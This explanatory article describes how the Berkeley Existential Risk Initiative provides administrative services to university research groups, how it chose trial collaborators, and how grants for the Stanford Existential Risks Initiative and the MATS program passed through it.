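# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaborations with university researchers and with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

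## What does BERI do for university researchers, and what is a trial collaboration?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free help with hiring, purchasing and other administration to university researchers who work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the groups study artificial intelligence. BERI is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, though it has worked with groups there and at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT. Since 2020 it has taken on new groups as "trial" collaborators through application rounds. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students that started in May 2020, was in the first cohort, and millions of dollars in grants for its programs later went through BERI.

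### From grantmaker to service provider

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at UC Berkeley, founded BERI in 2017 and at first ran it unpaid. He wanted to spend at most one day a week on it because he also had a full-time research job. The rest of the staff were a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors, according to BERI's (2017) grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

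One early grant to BERI came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-run future. Critch asked for $50,000. The fund gave all it had at the time, $14,838, and other donors supplied the rest. In the fund's short payout note, *March 2017* (2017), its manager explained that being outside any university would let BERI help several organizations and move faster than an office inside one of them. The manager knew Critch and thought the idea made sense, though BERI had no track record yet.

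For its first few years, BERI also gave money to other charities, on a larger scale than it provided services. Open Philanthropy granted BERI $403,890 for the service work in July 2017. That December, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program, according to Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI's first two grants, in September 2017, were $100,000 each to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In January 2018, it gave the Center for Applied Rationality $800,000 to help buy a permanent venue.

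BERI's grantmaking largely ended in 2019 and 2020. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand off its part in Tallinn's grants to charities, with Critch overseeing the move. *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019) reproduces the statement. The main successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and evaluates applications and then recommends grants to donors, chiefly Tallinn. SFF says it started with about $2 million from BERI's grants program, which Tallinn had originally donated to BERI. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019), a post by one of the people disbursing the money, announced that SFF planned to give out $1 million to $2 million in its first open round. By its next round, in the first half of 2020, SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking.

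BERI would keep administering one kind of grant, those made to individuals as part of a particular collaboration. BERI uses "collaboration" to mean a standing arrangement to provide services to a researcher or research group. It had not decided whether to repeat the open competition for individual grants it held in fall 2018.

Sawyer Bernath took over running BERI in 2020, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Bernath last edited in July 2022. Critch stayed on, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website describes him as BERI's volunteer president. BERI's main remaining business was providing services, and in May 2020 it offered them to new collaborators. *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020) invited applications from research groups and individual researchers with "long-termist" projects, meaning projects that aim to improve the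 far future.

### Why a research group would want an outside charity

A professor with a grant and a university administration already has, on paper, everything needed to hire people and buy things. The trouble is speed and flexibility. Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, gave a list of jobs that BERI takes on:

- hiring a research assistant for a month, on two days' notice
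- paying contractors in other countries
- paying monthly software subscriptions
- buying from a supplier that the university does not support
- hiring a software engineer, graphic designer, web developer or copy editor

A small company would do most of this in an afternoon. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, it also had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2017).

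In 2017, BERI also argued that a small charity can try out several contractors on short projects, with little bureaucracy, before committing to one. Such a charity can decide quickly whether to pay for something and has few restrictions on what it may pay for. It added that young researchers advance by publishing, so they have little reason to spend months turning a theoretical algorithm into working software or reproducing other people's results in usable form. The same work looks good on the résumé of a contractor who hopes to work in industry, where employers value finished products. By paying such contractors, BERI could get work done that a lab needed but its students had reason to avoid.

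From the start, BERI aimed partly to improve researchers' morale. It hoped they would feel that someone was "going above and beyond" for them. Bernath repeated the point five years later, saying that people feel better about their work when somebody unblocks stuck tasks.

In 2022, Bernath doubted that research on existential risk needs this service more than other research does. He suggested that people in this field might keep attempting odd, unpublishable projects that confuse university systems, while researchers on global poverty or animal welfare don't have this problem, but he thought this unlikely. Peter Wildeford replied with a different explanation for the lack of similar charities in other fields. In the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, far more of the long-term work happened at universities, in groups large enough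 to enter into big contracts. On this view, BERI removes ordinary university obstacles, and its mission determines which researchers it helps.

### What happens when a researcher asks for something

The fullest account of the process is in the 2017 proposal. At the time, BERI had one main partner, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research center at UC Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A hire went roughly as follows.

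1. A researcher or lab came to BERI with a gap to fill, and the two sides discussed whether BERI could fill it.
2. BERI's executive director, in consultation with its advisors, vetted the task for "impact and replaceability": whether the work mattered, and whether someone else could do it as well.
3. BERI found and engaged the contractor. The agreement was thus between BERI and the contractor, and the university's hiring procedure did not come into it.
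4. The contractor usually started on a small project, typically for two months, before BERI offered anything larger.
5. The contractor worked directly with the researchers, while BERI's operations manager dealt with onboarding, payroll and legal compliance.
6. BERI paid, out of money that donors had given it.

Two early jobs for CHAI show how the arrangement worked. In 2017 CHAI held its first conference at short notice and partly outside office hours, when university staff weren't available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, who could be there. BERI also helped with CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained herself. While CHAI was trying to hire a web contractor through the university, BERI lent it one of its own. Milli or a colleague would email the developer a request, and he usually dealt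 with it the same day, faster than she had managed herself and with almost no supervision. These accounts come from testimonials that BERI gathered for a funding request, so they were unlikely to include failures, but they are specific about the time saved and whose it was.

Purchases involve fewer steps. BERI pays the supplier or takes out the subscription itself, so the supplier doesn't need to be in the university's system. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (July 2023) lists equipment, software, food, hiring experts for research support, and access to an Uber account for travel as common examples.

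Researchers get most of this help through one contact at BERI. In BERI's anonymous survey of its collaborators in January 2022, respondents praised their contact for replying extremely quickly on email and Slack, needing very little administrative time from them, and helping one of them through "some tricky operations issues" in setting up an organization. The contact also gave advice, which one respondent rated as good about 90% of the time. In the other cases, the respondent thought following their own intuition would have been better.

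Outsiders cannot easily tell how often BERI turns down requests. In 2017 it planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and, where possible, the hours it saved researchers. It planned to share this record confidentially with funders but not post it on its website.

### Services, earmarked donations and grants

A sum that appears next to BERI's name is easy to misread, because BERI has both received and given away millions of dollars. When BERI provides a service, the researcher gets a contractor's time or a piece of equipment instead of cash, and BERI pays the full cost from its funds. Some of those funds are general support, which BERI may use for any of its work. For instance, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI set up new collaborations.

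Donors can also give BERI money for one particular collaboration. Open Philanthropy recommended $140,050 for BERI's work with David Krueger, a professor who studies AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations for 2026 includes $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as general support for BERI, and separately $57,000 from Tallinn for BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at UC Berkeley. It also includes $19,000 and $310,000 from the two donors for the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, with BERI as the charity that receives the money. Donors who give this way have already chosen the group, and BERI holds the money and makes sure it is spent on what the group needs.

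The July 2017 grant of $403,890 combined general and earmarked support. BERI had budgeted $162,490 for its core operations over a year and a half and $241,400 for contractors who would work with CHAI. It intended to move the CHAI money freely between roles, for example to pay for an engineer instead of an illustrator if the lab needed an engineer more.

This arrangement can overlap with fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charity of its own. BERI's 2026 job advertisement *Deputy Director* lists fiscal sponsorship and operational support as the two things BERI provides to university groups and "other projects". The deputy director will manage finances, support collaborations and handle compliance.

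*Grants that BERI makes* are money it gives to others, such as the $800,000 it gave to another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. This grantmaking passed mostly to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn gave his $5 million in 2017 for grants, so that figure doesn't show how much help BERI was giving to university labs.

### Main and trial collaborations

A trial collaboration is one BERI has recently begun after an application round, while a main collaboration is an established one. Both are with a particular group or researcher, and people who leave do not automatically keep BERI's help. One respondent to the 2022 survey had left a group that BERI supported, no longer qualified, and had to move operations to a different organization.

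In its 2023 call for trial collaborators, BERI invited university-affiliated research groups and individual academics whose research fits its mission to apply by August 31, and promised that successful applicants would be "eligible" for free support and services. The call describes the kinds of help available but gives no length for the trial, no limit on spending, and no rule for deciding which collaborations continue. It also doesn't reserve any service for main collaborators.

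The two-month trial in the 2017 proposal does not fill the gap. That policy covered contractors and employees BERI hired, and BERI wrote it three years before its first application round for research groups. The same reasoning may well apply to collaborations, though. BERI said its work partly involves responding to sporadic needs, which makes results hard to predict. If so, it can hardly know when it accepts a lab whether the lab will ask for one software subscription or a full-time engineer, and a trial is a low-commitment way to find out.

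Money probably matters too. BERI told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that it was hard to run an organization of this kind without being able to guarantee contractors at least a year of funding. General support lets BERI start working with a group before any donor has chosen to fund that group specifically. If the collaboration later needs a salaried engineer, it needs more money from a steadier source, which a donation earmarked for the group can provide.

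## How were trial collaborators chosen, and which groups were they?

BERI found its trial collaborators through open calls posted every year from 2020 to 2023 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The calls listed who was eligible and what help BERI offered, but included no scoring system, acceptance rate or limit on the number of winners. Most of the evidence about BERI's preferences therefore comes from the groups it picked.

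### The 2020 round

Before the first call, BERI had three active collaborators. It had worked with CHAI the longest, and the other two were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In *BERI seeking new collaborators*, Bernath wrote that BERI had given groups at these three universities more than $1 million in support since 2017.

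BERI's May 2020 call for university-affiliated groups and individuals with "long-termist projects" gave no deadline. Bernath added that BERI was ready to help people try new ways of working, particularly because of Covid-19. Universities had closed their campuses that spring, so groups that needed to move events online or pay people remotely had more reason than usual to seek outside help.

BERI announced six trial collaborations in the July 2020 edition of *EA Organization Updates* (2020), a monthly roundup of news from effective altruist organizations:

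- the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, under Philip Thomas, who works on making machine learning safe and fair
- Meir Friedenberg and Joe Halpern, computer scientists at Cornell
- the InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley, under Anca Dragan, who studies how robots and people interact
- SERI, which was about two months old
- Yale Effective Altruism, for discussion groups on existential risk
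- Baobao Zhang and Sarah Kreps, political scientists at Cornell

The trial collaborators were more varied than the three centers BERI already supported. They included two computer science labs, two pairs of researchers at the same university, and a campus group that wanted help with discussions instead of research. BERI evidently did not require a group to work only on existential risk or to have a long record.

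Several of the winners already had ties to BERI's existing partners. Dragan was a professor at CHAI. CHAI's news in the July roundup included a paper she had written with two CHAI colleagues about robots that learn what people want but misjudge which options those people had. It also included a paper by Halpern that used a gambling problem to test whether limited computing power helps explain people's predictable irrationality. Zhang had surveyed the American public's views on AI with Allan Dafoe, who led a group at FHI. BERI may have known these applicants, or known people who could vouch for them. But connections didn't necessarily decide the outcome, since the field was small and a call on the EA Forum would mostly reach people already close to it.

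### The calls of 2021, 2022 and 2023

Bernath posted the next two calls, under the name sawyer, on April 29, 2021 and May 17, 2022. The terms hardly changed, with both calls offering the same free services to the same kinds of applicants. By July 2021, within weeks of that year's deadline, BERI was launching five new trial collaborations.

Elizabeth Cooper, who became BERI's deputy director, posted the fourth call on July 14, 2023. BERI invited "research groups and individual academics". The earlier wording allowed for student societies, and BERI had accepted one, Yale Effective Altruism, in 2020. That group would have had a harder time qualifying under the 2023 wording.

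Applicants also no longer needed a "longtermist" project, only research that fit BERI's mission. BERI had said in each of its calls that its mission was to improve human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing. The purpose was therefore much the same, but the new wording was easier to accept for academics who weren't longtermists, such as a computer scientist studying how AI systems fail.

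BERI gave no reason for either change. In the 2023 call, it also stated more explicitly that it meant to provide help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". This suggests that a lab with a capable and flexible administration had a weaker case, however good its research.

| Call | Deadline | Who could apply | Required subject | New collaborators that year |
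|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | None in the post | University-affiliated groups and individuals | "Long-termist projects" | 6 |
| April 2021 | June 20 | University-affiliated groups and individuals | "Long-termist projects" | 5 |
| May 2022 | June 26 | University-affiliated groups and individuals | "Longtermist projects" | At least 8 (estimate) |
| July 2023 | August 31 | University-affiliated research groups and individual academics | Research that fits BERI's mission | At least 16 (estimate) |

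The figures for 2020 and 2021 are the trial collaborations that BERI announced. Those for 2022 and 2023 are estimates from BERI's totals. BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, when it surveyed the people it helped. Two years later it had 37, a net gain of 23, and it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* (2024). If "twice" is exact and BERI counted the same way both times, the smallest numbers that fit are eight newcomers in 2022 and sixteen in 2023, with one collaboration ending. More departures would mean more newcomers. The estimates also include anyone who joined outside an application round.

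For more on each year's groups, BERI's *Transparency* page links to annual reports for 2020 through 2023, which BERI says summarize all of its activities.

BERI also had a 2024 cohort, which Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to expand. Open Philanthropy described what applicants would get in almost the same words as the 2023 call. The cohort may have consisted of people who applied in August 2023 and started the following year, or BERI may have held another round on the same terms. As of December 2025, the EA Forum's list of posts about BERI had no call later than July 2023. BERI's 2026 home page still lists university collaborations as part of its work but does not advertise an application round.

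### What can be inferred about the selection

The published requirements are essentially a university affiliation and a suitable subject. Many more people meet both than BERI could help, so it must have used other considerations, including two practical ones that are fairly easy to identify.

Money was one factor in how many groups BERI chose. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 was meant to enlarge a cohort, which implies that BERI would otherwise have had to turn away, or stop looking for, groups it was willing to support. The earlier Open Philanthropy grant for setting up new collaborations had a similar purpose. An applicant's chances therefore depended on how much general support BERI had that year as well as on the merits of the application.

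The other is staff time. Until 2023 BERI had only one full-time core staff member, who could reply quickly to only a limited number of groups. When the core staff grew to two in 2023, the number of new collaborators doubled. The second employee probably made this possible, although BERI doesn't give that as the reason.

BERI may also have judged whole groups by the "impact and replaceability" test it set for individual tasks in 2017, but the calls do not mention it.

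A list of winners is weak evidence of more specific selection criteria. The 2020 list contains four groups or pairs with technical or social science expertise relevant to AI, which could reflect a preference for AI or just who applied. The number of applicants BERI rejected also matters. Accepting six of eight applications would mean that BERI took nearly everyone who qualified, while accepting six of eighty would mean that it had strong views about which groups deserved help.

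Some researchers may have become collaborators without going through an application round. David Krueger, the AI safety professor, was already working with BERI in April 2022, when the foundation Good Ventures made a grant for their collaboration. The 2022 call came out a month later, so he had either applied in 2021 or made a separate arrangement. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BERI for a project by Samuel Bowman of New York University to develop a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models. Applications for that year's round closed on June 26, so the grant probably did not depend on the result. A donor who wanted to fund a professor's work flexibly could have connected the professor with BERI without a competition.

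### Which trials lasted

The calls included no rule for turning a trial into a main collaboration, so later funding and hiring are the best available signs that a trial had become established.

By mid-2021, about a year after SERI's trial began, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was recommending grants for BERI's work with SERI, FHI, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The other three were established research centers or had grown out of one, so a major funder was already supporting SERI in the same way as BERI's older partners.

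The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which wasn't in the 2020 cohort, also became a lasting partner. In 2021 BERI hired Anthony Barrett as a salaried senior policy analyst to work with it, which suggests that BERI expected the collaboration to continue. Donors were still earmarking money for the collaboration in 2026.

Few of the early trials appear to have failed. BERI began with three collaborators and added six in 2020 and five in 2021, for a total of 14, the same number it had in January 2022. The simplest explanation is that all eleven trials were still running, but the match could be a coincidence. For example, GovAI had been part of FHI and was becoming an independent nonprofit in 2021. If BERI still counted it as a university collaboration, and it was not one of the five new trials, some other collaboration must have ended.

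Even a complete list of the groups BERI kept working with would be weak evidence of how demanding the trials were. A group that makes no requests costs BERI almost nothing, so BERI has no pressing reason to end the arrangement. A trial could remain open for years with hardly any activity.

### The Autonomous Learning Laboratory

The laboratory in Massachusetts used BERI much more. Its co-director, Philip Thomas, works on what he calls Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. These let the user define a harm at the start and set a limit on how likely it may be. With most machine learning methods, the user gets the model that performs best on the available data and finds out only later whether it does harm.

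To do so, the user writes a function *g* that is above zero whenever a model behaves unacceptably, and picks a small probability δ. If the algorithm *a* receives data *D*, and *a*(*D*) is the model it returns, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose a bank wants a model for approving loans, and will not accept a gap of more than five percentage points between the approval rates for men and women. It defines *g* as the size of the gap minus five points and sets δ to 0.05. The algorithm then has at most a 5% chance of returning a model whose true gap is larger than five points.

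A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to choose a promising model and the other to test it by calculating a cautious upper estimate of *g*. If this estimate is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, which an ordinary algorithm would not do. The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the data and on *g* capturing the harm that people actually care about.

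Few programmers would build all this from scratch, so Thomas wanted a software library that would let them use such algorithms easily. Turning algorithms into usable software was one of the jobs BERI had set out to do in 2017.

In late 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund granted BERI $250,000 to pay a software developer for 12 months, about 12% of the fund's total payout for that round. The fund judged the proposal for itself, and being a BERI collaborator did not entitle the laboratory to the money. The fund accepted 54% of applications in that round, excluding those it rejected at first glance. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives the fund's reasons for the grant.

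Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who evaluated the proposal for the fund, thought the Seldonian framework "centers real safety concerns in a useful way" compared with many other ways of thinking about machine learning. He was less enthusiastic about the algorithms that existed at the time, so the grant was made in the hope that Thomas would develop the general approach further.

Hubinger's main doubt was that Thomas, who had very little experience hiring and supervising research engineers, might struggle to turn the money into useful software. Hubinger and BERI both gave him some help with managing engineers. BERI had employed engineers for CHAI, so it could offer experience as well as a payroll. It advertised for a machine learning software engineer on November 10, 2021, and the timing suggests this may have been the job at Thomas's laboratory.

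The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $150,000 for the laboratory in 2022. The two sums total $400,000. The group had started two years earlier with only a promise of free services.

The library now exists, and the University of Massachusetts credits Thomas on its website with starting it and says he still supervises and contributes to its development. Hubinger had feared that the grant might not lead to productive engineering, but a working library that its founder still maintains is good evidence that it did. Whether the library makes AI safer depends on how many developers use it and whether they can specify in advance the harms they most need to prevent.

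## What did BERI do for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and who paid for it?

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, wrote to Paul Edwards, a new Stanford hire, to ask whether he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards had never met Luby but accepted immediately. He had worked on climate change for 30 years and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war. By spring 2020 the class was in its second year and had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). It covered nuclear war, climate change, uncontrollable AI, and natural and artificial plagues.

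The class attracted more interest than Luby expected, and people from the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy contacted him about doing more for students. SERI launched on May 15, 2020, led by Luby and Edwards. It planned a series of talks and a summer program for undergraduates, who had to find a mentor and write a research proposal. Successful applicants would get $7,500 each, and Open Philanthropy would pay for 10 to 20 projects. Scores of students applied.

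SERI soon expanded its activities. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a charity recommendation for donors, describes an April 2021 conference whose speakers included Stuart Russell of CHAI and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty. SERI also ran four reading groups, and its summer program had become a ten-week fellowship hosted jointly with researchers from FHI at Oxford. Fellows had studied the "nuclear hotline" between governments and tried to forecast how quickly AI might advance once it reached a critical level.

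### What BERI paid for, and why Stanford didn't

The most specific account of what BERI did for SERI after taking it on in 2020 comes from Ozzie Gooen, who evaluated a $60,000 grant for the Long-Term Future Fund. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), he wrote that BERI would spend the money on:

- stipends and other support for researchers for about a year
- seed grants to graduate students working on existential risk
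- a spring conference
- future courses on existential risk at Stanford
- miscellaneous costs and BERI's own core operations

Because of the last item, SERI's programs would not have received the full $60,000. Gooen added that such grants typically pay for part-time help and small operational tasks across many of a group's projects. He thought a dollar spent this way probably did somewhat more good than another dollar given directly to the group.

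He explained that SERI used BERI because universities tend not to fund many kinds of useful things, and the most prestigious ones sometimes have the most restrictive rules. He had used BERI to pay contractors for his own forecasting project, Foretold.io, and was sure he could not have paid them otherwise. He therefore knew BERI's work first-hand but had also benefited from it, and he did not name any Stanford rule that stood in SERI's way.

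Stanford could accept money for SERI, including for student fellowships. In December 2019, before SERI existed, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to the university for Luby and Edwards (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, 2019). In January 2021 it recommended another $1.5 million over two years to SERI directly. Luby and Edwards planned to use that grant for student fellowships, research, career development, talks and faculty support.

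A likelier obstacle is that some fellows may not have been Stanford students. The 2020 program was for undergraduates, and SERI's website still described a fellowship for Stanford undergraduates the following spring. But Gooen, discussing a similar program in Switzerland, noted that SERI's summer program accepted applicants from around the world. A university already has a way to pay its own students, but paying a student at another university, perhaps in another country, for ten weeks of work is much closer to the jobs BERI had taken on for other groups.

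Stanford remained the natural employer for long-term staff. SERI's parent, the Center for International Security and Cooperation, sought about $100,000 a year to employ a postdoctoral researcher and another $100,000 a year toward Edwards's salary. Founders Pledge presented both as gifts to SERI at Stanford, with no role for BERI.

### The money for SERI's own programs

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to BERI for SERI's own programs, both for its summer fellowships. The first, for $210,000, was for stipends alone. It would have paid for 28 fellows if stipends were still $7,500 each, as in 2020. The second, for $400,000, supported the program as a whole. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022) describes the program's aim as matching promising students with mentors.

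The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the other main source of funding, recommended $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $14,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, as general support for BERI's collaboration with SERI (*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021).

| Date | Source | Purpose | Amount to BERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Stipends for summer fellows | $210,000 |
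| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | General support for SERI | $60,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | General support for the collaboration | $333,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (McCaleb) | General support for the collaboration | $14,000 |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Summer fellowships | $400,000 |

The fellowship grants total $610,000 and the general support $407,000, just over $1 million altogether. General support could also pay for fellows, so donors intended at least $610,000 for the summer program.

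Most of these figures are recommended grants, which may differ from the amounts paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of its recommended grants might not happen if they proved difficult or slow to arrange. Open Philanthropy also recommends grants for others to pay, chiefly the foundation Good Ventures. This may explain why the first fellowship grant has two dates. Open Philanthropy later described it as its March 2021 support, while Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021) dates the award to May. A gap of that length would matter to a program that had to promise students money before the summer.

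The 2021 recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was large for a group barely a year old. In the same round, the fund recommended $495,000 for BERI's work with FHI and $37,000 for its work with CSER, plus another $145,000 to CSER through Cambridge. Six evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and the two donors decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The fund designed the process to favor applicants that at least one evaluator was excited about, so a large recommendation did not require a consensus. Any evaluator could veto the fund's public endorsement of a grant, but none did so for this one.

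EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* reports that SERI had received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, but none of that money went through BERI. The entry's footnote leads to the fund's round in the second half of 2020. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $69,000 from Tallinn and $56,000 from McCaleb, with Stanford University as the receiving charity. The entry omits the $347,000 that the fund recommended through BERI in 2021.

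With that $125,000 and Open Philanthropy's two grants, donors committed about $1.9 million to Stanford for SERI and the teaching that led to it. That is nearly twice what they sent through BERI for the same purposes, which fits the idea that BERI handled only what the university found awkward.

Open Philanthropy accounts for about four-fifths of the combined total. Gooen wrote that both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted SERI to have more varied funding, which was part of the case for the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. He saw a risk that his fund would defeat that purpose by copying Open Philanthropy's judgment, so he spoke to a few people close to Stanford's effective altruism community. They gave SERI "glowing reviews", though their closeness to the community made them less independent referees.

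### MATS

The largest sums went to MATS, originally the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program, which started under SERI and later outgrew it. MATS pairs experienced researchers with people who want to work on AI alignment, the effort to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $195,000 to BERI for the first program, in which students would work under a mentor for two months.

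The next cohort cost BERI's donors five times as much. By then MATS also had talks and workshops, and it aimed to introduce its scholars to alignment researchers in Berkeley.

| Date | Source | Purpose | Amount to BERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | First cohort | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Third cohort | $2,047,268 |
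| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Fourth cohort | $428,942 |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support for MATS | $885,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | General support for MATS London | $282,300 |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | MATS, with AI Safety Support | $2,641,368 |

The total is about $7.5 million, more than seven times the amount that went through BERI for SERI's own programs. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million of the total. The figure for the second cohort includes Open Philanthropy's January 2023 revision.

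The $885,000 is one of three amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists for MATS in the same row. It is a "speculation grant", which the fund awards before its evaluators have finished. The second amount, $48,000, is the fund's own recommendation. The third, $297,818, is from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that ran at the same time and for which Tallinn was also the largest donor.

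Only the $885,000 was meant to be granted, not the three amounts' total of $1,230,818. When an early grant was larger than the evaluators' eventual recommendation, it replaced the recommendation. In MATS's case, it also replaced the second of Lightspeed's two installments, which was the full $297,818 because the first was zero.

The evaluators' figure was much lower. Without the early grant, the other two amounts would have totaled $345,818, about 39% of what MATS was due to get. So the speculation grant increased the total MATS was due to get, rather than just paying part of it early.

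MATS London, the program's British arm, had no speculation grant, so both of its Lightspeed installments, $185,300 and later $97,000, counted. A summary of BERI's tax filings by Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists $881,000 received from Founders Pledge for MATS London and for BERI's work with CHAI and CLTC. The summary doesn't divide the sum among the three or show whether it includes Tallinn's grant.

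Another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, also held money for MATS. It received $1,538,000 for the third cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 to it for the fourth cohort and later added $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 program. BERI's share of Open Philanthropy's support fell from 57% for the third cohort to 26% for the fourth. A total for BERI alone therefore understates MATS's funding, and changes in that total partly reflect which charity received the money.

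### How MATS became independent

MATS left SERI first. Open Philanthropy still described the program as SERI's when it recommended its June 2023 grant. Five months later it described MATS as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI. By then the program was called "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and covered AI governance and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) as well as alignment. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still used "SERI" in the program's name in its announcement for the second half of 2023.

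The split makes sense given the size and location of MATS. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3.6 million for the third MATS cohort through BERI and AI Safety Support, compared with the $1.5 million over two years that it granted directly to SERI in 2021. With that budget, MATS was built around researchers in Berkeley and had an arm in London, so it had little practical need for a student initiative at Stanford.

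MATS still needed a charity to receive its money. BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, as MATS's *Financial Transparency* states, and MATS then began operating through its own charity, MATS Research. MATS Research already existed as a legal entity and has posted a 990-N for 2023, the brief notice that US charities with very little income file instead of a full tax return.

BERI made five payments to the new charity:

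| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | $1,000 |
| February 2, 2024 | $499,000 |
| May 10, 2024 | $500,000 |
| June 3, 2024 | $500,000 |
| March 5, 2025 | $450,000 |

The first payment was probably a test, since the first two add up to exactly $500,000. All five total $1.95 million. MATS lists them as donations, but BERI was most likely passing on money that donors had already given it for MATS. If so, adding these payments to the $7.5 million would count the same money twice.

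The handover took more than a year, and donors made payments during that time. Grantable, another database of US tax filings, lists a 2024 payment from Good Ventures to BERI for MATS. It may have been part of the grant Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2023. If so, BERI was still receiving money for MATS after it had stopped sponsoring the program.

BERI provided $1.5 million of MATS Research's revenue in 2024, its first year. That was about 24% of the $6.3 million total reported in Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*. In 2025, BERI's $450,000 was about 2% of the cash donations that MATS lists.

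By then the main donors were paying MATS directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records two grants to MATS Research totaling $3,382,029. MATS reports receiving $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November, the same total. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's recommendations are paid in full, even if part of the money arrives months later. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures gave MATS about $20 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had recommended for it through BERI from 2021 to 2023.

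### Does BERI still work with SERI?

SERI is still active and held a symposium in 2026. The Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page describes SERI as a partner that promotes research on preventing existential risks. The risks it names include nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change, but not AI, which was one of the original course's four subjects. Luby's lab works on infectious disease, so the list may reflect the lab's interests more than SERI's. AI may also be less prominent at SERI now that MATS has left.

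BERI's present role is less clear. It last received a sizable grant for SERI's own programs in June 2022, when it got the $400,000 for summer fellowships. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed recommendations for BERI's general support and for one of BERI's other collaborations, but none for BERI's collaboration with SERI apart from MATS.

On the other hand, the tax filing that Cause IQ summarizes lists Stanford among BERI's "main" university collaborations, along with Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst and Princeton. If this means SERI, then SERI was no longer a trial collaboration, as it had been in 2020. But BERI named only the universities, so it could have been helping a different group at Stanford. BERI can also support a collaborator from its general funds, so the lack of earmarked grants doesn't prove the arrangement has ended. It probably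 means BERI is no longer paying for a large summer program at SERI, which would be hard to fund without a donor.

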